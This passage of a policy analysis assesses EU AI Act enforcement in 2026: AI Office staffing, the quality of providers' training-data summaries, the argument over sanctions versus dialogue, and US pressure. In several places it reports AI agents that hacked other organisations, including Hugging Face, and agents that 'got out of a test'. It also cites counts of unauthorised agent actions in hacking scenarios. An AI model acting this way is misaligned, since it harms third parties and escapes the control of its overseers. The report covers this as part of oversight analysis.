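The number of fines is a poor measure of how well the rules work. A fined company could carry on as before, and the Commission could get a provider to fix a dangerous weakness without fining it. The first proceedings under the Digital Services Act (DSA) produced no fines in their first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission started asking questions and opening cases. Better indicators are whether the AI Office has enough staff, whether providers comply with the Act, whether the Commission uses stronger tools when talks fail, and how far other governments can obstruct enforcement.

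### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

Published staffing figures range from 34 to 145 because they count different things. Several come from the Commission. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure for the unit that evaluates models, and the news agency AP reported an expansion in July.

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | The whole AI Office, in six teams | A Commission official, to Soares, July 2026 |
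| More than 40 | The AI safety unit | Virkkunen, in a reply reported by Pisonero Hernández, June 2026 |
| 38 | The AI safety team | The same official, to Soares |
| 36 | The unit that evaluates models | Stan, July 2026 |
| About 35 | People who work on enforcement | Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, to Soares |
| 34 | The regulation and compliance team | The same official, to Soares |
| 38 more | Extra posts for enforcement | Soares and AP, July 2026 |

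The figures of 36, 38 and more than 40 probably describe the same unit, counted on different dates or in different ways. Adding the compliance team gives 72 people, about half of the Office.

The 38 extra posts should not count as staff yet. Soares reported on 30 July that the Commission had only proposed them and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. AP wrote a day later that the EU was "now expanding" the Office by that number. Soares's account is more specific and probably right, although the Commission may have moved some staff over in the meantime. If all the new posts went to the AI safety team, it would double in size.

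Whether the Office has enough staff depends on its workload. More than 30 companies received requests for information in August, so the compliance team has roughly one person per company to read the answers, alongside its other work. The Digital Omnibus also made the Office responsible for many AI systems, which Christoph expects to stretch it further.

Testing takes even more time. If half of the 36 people in the evaluation unit ran tests in teams of six, and each test took three months from planning to report, they could finish 12 evaluations a year. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably soon pass the threshold for systemic risk. At that rate, the Office could not test each of them every year without outside help. It has contractors and the Scientific Panel, but officials still have to choose the testers, set the terms of access and defend the results.

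The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising GPAI models by 2030, according to Christoph. Even with all 38 extra posts, the two teams would have 110. Pour Demain campaigns for tougher enforcement, so its figure reflects one side of the debate. Christoph adds that the Commission's DSA team started with more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest comparison for testing, but it does not enforce a law, so its researchers never have to draft preliminary findings, rule on confidentiality claims or defend a fine in court. Its total staff should therefore be compared with the AI Office's evaluation unit and contractors, not with all 145 people at the office. The institute also publishes test results, such as its count of unauthorised actions by agents in 122 runs of a hacking scenario. Similar published results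 from the AI Office would be better evidence of its capacity than any staffing figure.

Enforcement also depends on the staff's expertise. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most people in the AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise is useful for the hacking incidents, but the Office probably depends more on its contractors for biological and chemical risks.

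### Do providers comply? The evidence from training summaries

Outsiders can't see most of what providers do under Articles 53 to 55. The exception is the summary of training content, which every provider has to publish. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, has checked how many did. It published its results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) on 7 August, five days after the Commission's powers took effect.

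The researchers found 39 published summaries and graded 38 for transparency and usefulness. They based the grades on the text of the Act and the Commission's explanatory notice, using a method from a peer-reviewed paper they had presented in June. Most summaries averaged a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. AIAL also judged that 20 models needed a summary but had none. It left out older models, whose providers have until August 2027 to publish one.

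If each summary covered one model, 39 of 59 models would have complied, about two-thirds. The real share is uncertain because some companies publish one summary for a whole family of models. AIAL criticises Google for this because a company can train models in the same family differently. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries, which often show important differences.

The most serious fault concerns web data. The Commission's template asks providers for the main domains they scraped, but AIAL found no provider that named specific websites. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but a reader of Anthropic's summary cannot check whether Reddit was a source. Most providers mention Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used. Some, including Mistral, do not identify their crawlers, so website owners do not know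 which ones to block.

The summaries have other faults. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. xAI's summary for Grok does not mention removing child sexual abuse material. Many summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

A poor grade does not prove a breach, because "usefulness" is partly a matter of opinion and a company could fill in every field of the template and still get a low mark. The count of missing summaries also depends on disputed judgements. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AIAL accepts that one might be enough if Sol is built on Luna and does not differ significantly from it. Euractiv, which reported on the study with comments from providers and the AI Office, described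 the labs as "at odds" with the EU over their disclosures. The missing domains are harder to excuse, because the template asks for them directly.

AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei had all recently released models without one. The Commission's August requests went partly to companies with no summary, so they addressed the right problem. However, the companies that received copyright questions may not be the providers of AIAL's 20 models, because one company can have several models and the Commission has not published its list of recipients.

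AIAL also reported that many more providers had published summaries by the time enforcement began. The duty to publish them had already applied for a year, so some companies may have complied because fines were approaching, after talks had failed to persuade them. Others may have needed that long to prepare them.

### Early sanctions or patient dialogue

#### The case for using the powers early

Before August, SaferAI and other organisations sent an open letter asking Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". The French organisation CeSIA and six other European groups sent a letter on 9 July with the support of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, according to CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, describes a letter, signed by its director, that asked the same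 two people to make full use of the powers over models with systemic risk. These are almost certainly the same letter.

The signatories' main argument is about credibility. Soares reports that they wrote that the whole regime depends on the Commission using penalties "in appropriate circumstances". CeSIA adds that the EU's sovereignty is at stake, because the EU has little influence over the race between AI companies if it does not apply its own laws.

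Touzet wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models because it has so few staff. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. A regulator needs evidence of a breach before it can fine anyone, and that evidence is hardest to find before an incident. Evaluations would help, because the Commission can test a model for systemic risk without suspecting a breach.

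In their November letter to EU leaders, CeSIA and two other think tanks asked for "the full escalation ladder", up to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The AIAL study supports this point, because companies that leave gaps in a public document may also leave gaps in their confidential risk assessments.

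#### The Commission's case for dialogue

The European Commission argues that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it, so talks can improve their safety work without a formal case. Talks also suit a small office, because it doesn't have to establish a breach and providers have nothing to challenge in court.

OpenAI and Anthropic reported their hacking incidents early, which gives this approach some support. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative". But the AI Office still had to send both companies formal requests, which Mätzler reads as a sign that it now expects companies to have prepared.

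Virkkunen has given a reason to doubt that talks are enough. In the interview reported in *KI-Angriffe*, she said that tough global competition puts some companies under pressure and creates a clear danger that they will release products without testing them enough. Such a company has a commercial reason to prolong talks while it continues to sell its products.

#### Industry's case for restraint

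In July 2025 about 50 large European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy, asked the Commission for a two-year pause that would also have covered the rules for GPAI models. They complained that the rules were "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex" and that neither regulators nor companies were ready, but they did not object to the Act's principles, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* (2025). They feared that Europe would fall behind in both developing and using AI.

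Part of this argument is out of date. The companies complained that the Code of Practice had not appeared, but it came out days later, and legislators later postponed only the rules for high-risk systems. The point about clarity still applies where the law is disputed, especially on testing before a model's release. A fine based on a disputed requirement could lead to a court defeat that narrows the Act for every later case, a risk that does not arise with a fine for a missing training summary.

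#### The record after four months

The Commission has moved beyond talks but has not yet used its strongest powers. On 31 July its officials said they were in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and would see whether to follow up "more formally" (Reuters). The Office sent formal requests in August and more questions in the autumn. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, had reported that the Office was expected to begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. The August questions covered those problems.

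The DSA provides a benchmark for how quickly the Commission opens cases. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, four months after the duties for the largest platforms began. If it opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, it will have taken four to five months from the start of its AI powers, about as long as in the X case. This comparison makes the AI Office look slightly faster than it should, because it had already spent a year in talks with providers.

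*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The criticism of resourcing has better support so far, but that could change by the summer of 2027, because a provider should not need a year to explain how its agents got out of a test.

### Pressure from the United States

#### Trump and the fines

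Most companies with the most advanced models are American, so a strict EU case can quickly become a trade dispute. After the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. That fine was unrelated to the AI Act, but a case under that Act against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably meet the same response.

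The record only partly supports the charge that the EU singles out American firms. The August requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and in July the Commission also fined AliExpress, which is owned by the Chinese group Alibaba. The first two formal AI cases would both concern American companies, but both companies had disclosed that their agents hacked other organisations.

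It is hard to know whether threats have slowed the Commission, because legal doubts could also explain the delay. According to Uuk, Virkkunen said in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite American resistance. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may ease the pressure somewhat. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported that Brussels hopes a weakened Trump will make a global agreement on AI more likely. But Trump remains president and can still threaten the EU over a fine.

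#### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. AFP's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* reports the company as saying that the US Department of Commerce had ordered this on national security grounds. The Commission said it was assessing the effect on European users and that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, so the suspension had ended at least for public bodies.

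Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She used the episode to push for quick adoption of proposals favouring European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on them. According to the EU, companies from outside the bloc supply more than 80% of its digital products and services, so new purchasing rules would take years to make much difference.

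The suspension matters for enforcement because the AI Act works only if a provider can do what the Commission demands. Suppose Birch's provider is American, and the Commission orders it to give testers access to the model by 15 March. On 10 March the US government orders it to stop all foreign access. The provider must then either break American law or fail to give access under Article 92, which is a ground for a fine. If fined, it would argue that it acted neither intentionally nor negligently because it had no choice. A court might accept that, and would at least have a strong reason to reduce the fine.

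The Commission could still ask for documents, unless the American order covered those too, and it could pursue earlier breaches. If the provider had taken Birch off the EU market, the immediate risk to Europeans would be smaller. But the Commission might never find out whether the model was safe, and the medical software firm that builds on Birch would lose its supplier without the notice period that the Commission could include in its own order.

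### What to watch in 2027

| What to watch | Sign of success | Sign of failure | Where an outsider can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training summaries | The missing ones appear, and they name the main scraped domains | A new count finds the same gaps | Providers' websites and AIAL's list |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | The Commission opens cases early in the year or explains why it will not | It is still assessing the replies in the summer | Commission announcements and speeches |
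| Model evaluations | The Office completes at least one and publishes its main findings | It relies only on what companies tell it | Summaries of AI Board meetings and calls for experts |
| Incidents | The Office hears of them first from providers | Journalists and researchers keep finding unreported ones | Press reports, compared with Commission statements |
| Staff | The EU budget includes the 38 posts, and the Office fills them | The posts disappear or stay vacant | The 2027 budget, job advertisements and replies to Parliament |
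| Equal treatment | Companies that ignore requests face the same consequences wherever they are based | Chinese firms ignore requests without a penalty, or American cases stall after threats | Case announcements and published summaries |

Fewer incident reports could mean that models have become safer or that companies define "serious incident" more narrowly. The number of missing training summaries may jump after 2 August 2027, when the duty to publish them starts to cover older models, so a fair comparison with earlier figures has to exclude those models.

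The legal ground that the Commission chooses in the OpenAI case will be revealing. Stan reports that one of the two models that hacked Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. A case based on a version already on the EU market would be more likely to survive in court, but it would not settle whether the Act covers a company's most advanced models before release.

Much of the evidence will stay confidential, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence that the Commission is inactive. The Commission does not have to publish its requests, the replies, its test reports or its fines on model providers. Virkkunen described the subjects of the requests in Dublin on 14 October but, Constantin notes, did not name the companies.

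One way for outsiders to find out more is through members of the European Parliament, who can put written questions to the Commission. The Commission gave the figure of more than 40 safety staff in reply to one of them, Piotr Müller of Poland. Members could also ask how many evaluations the Office has started, how many qualified alerts it has received and how many companies missed a deadline. These totals would not reveal business secrets.

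EU residents can also request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access, and the Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. It may refuse if disclosure would harm an investigation, and the EU courts have allowed it to presume such harm for competition case files. A request for OpenAI's replies would almost certainly fail, but one for the Office's template for evaluation reports, or for a finished report with the business secrets removed, would have a better chance.
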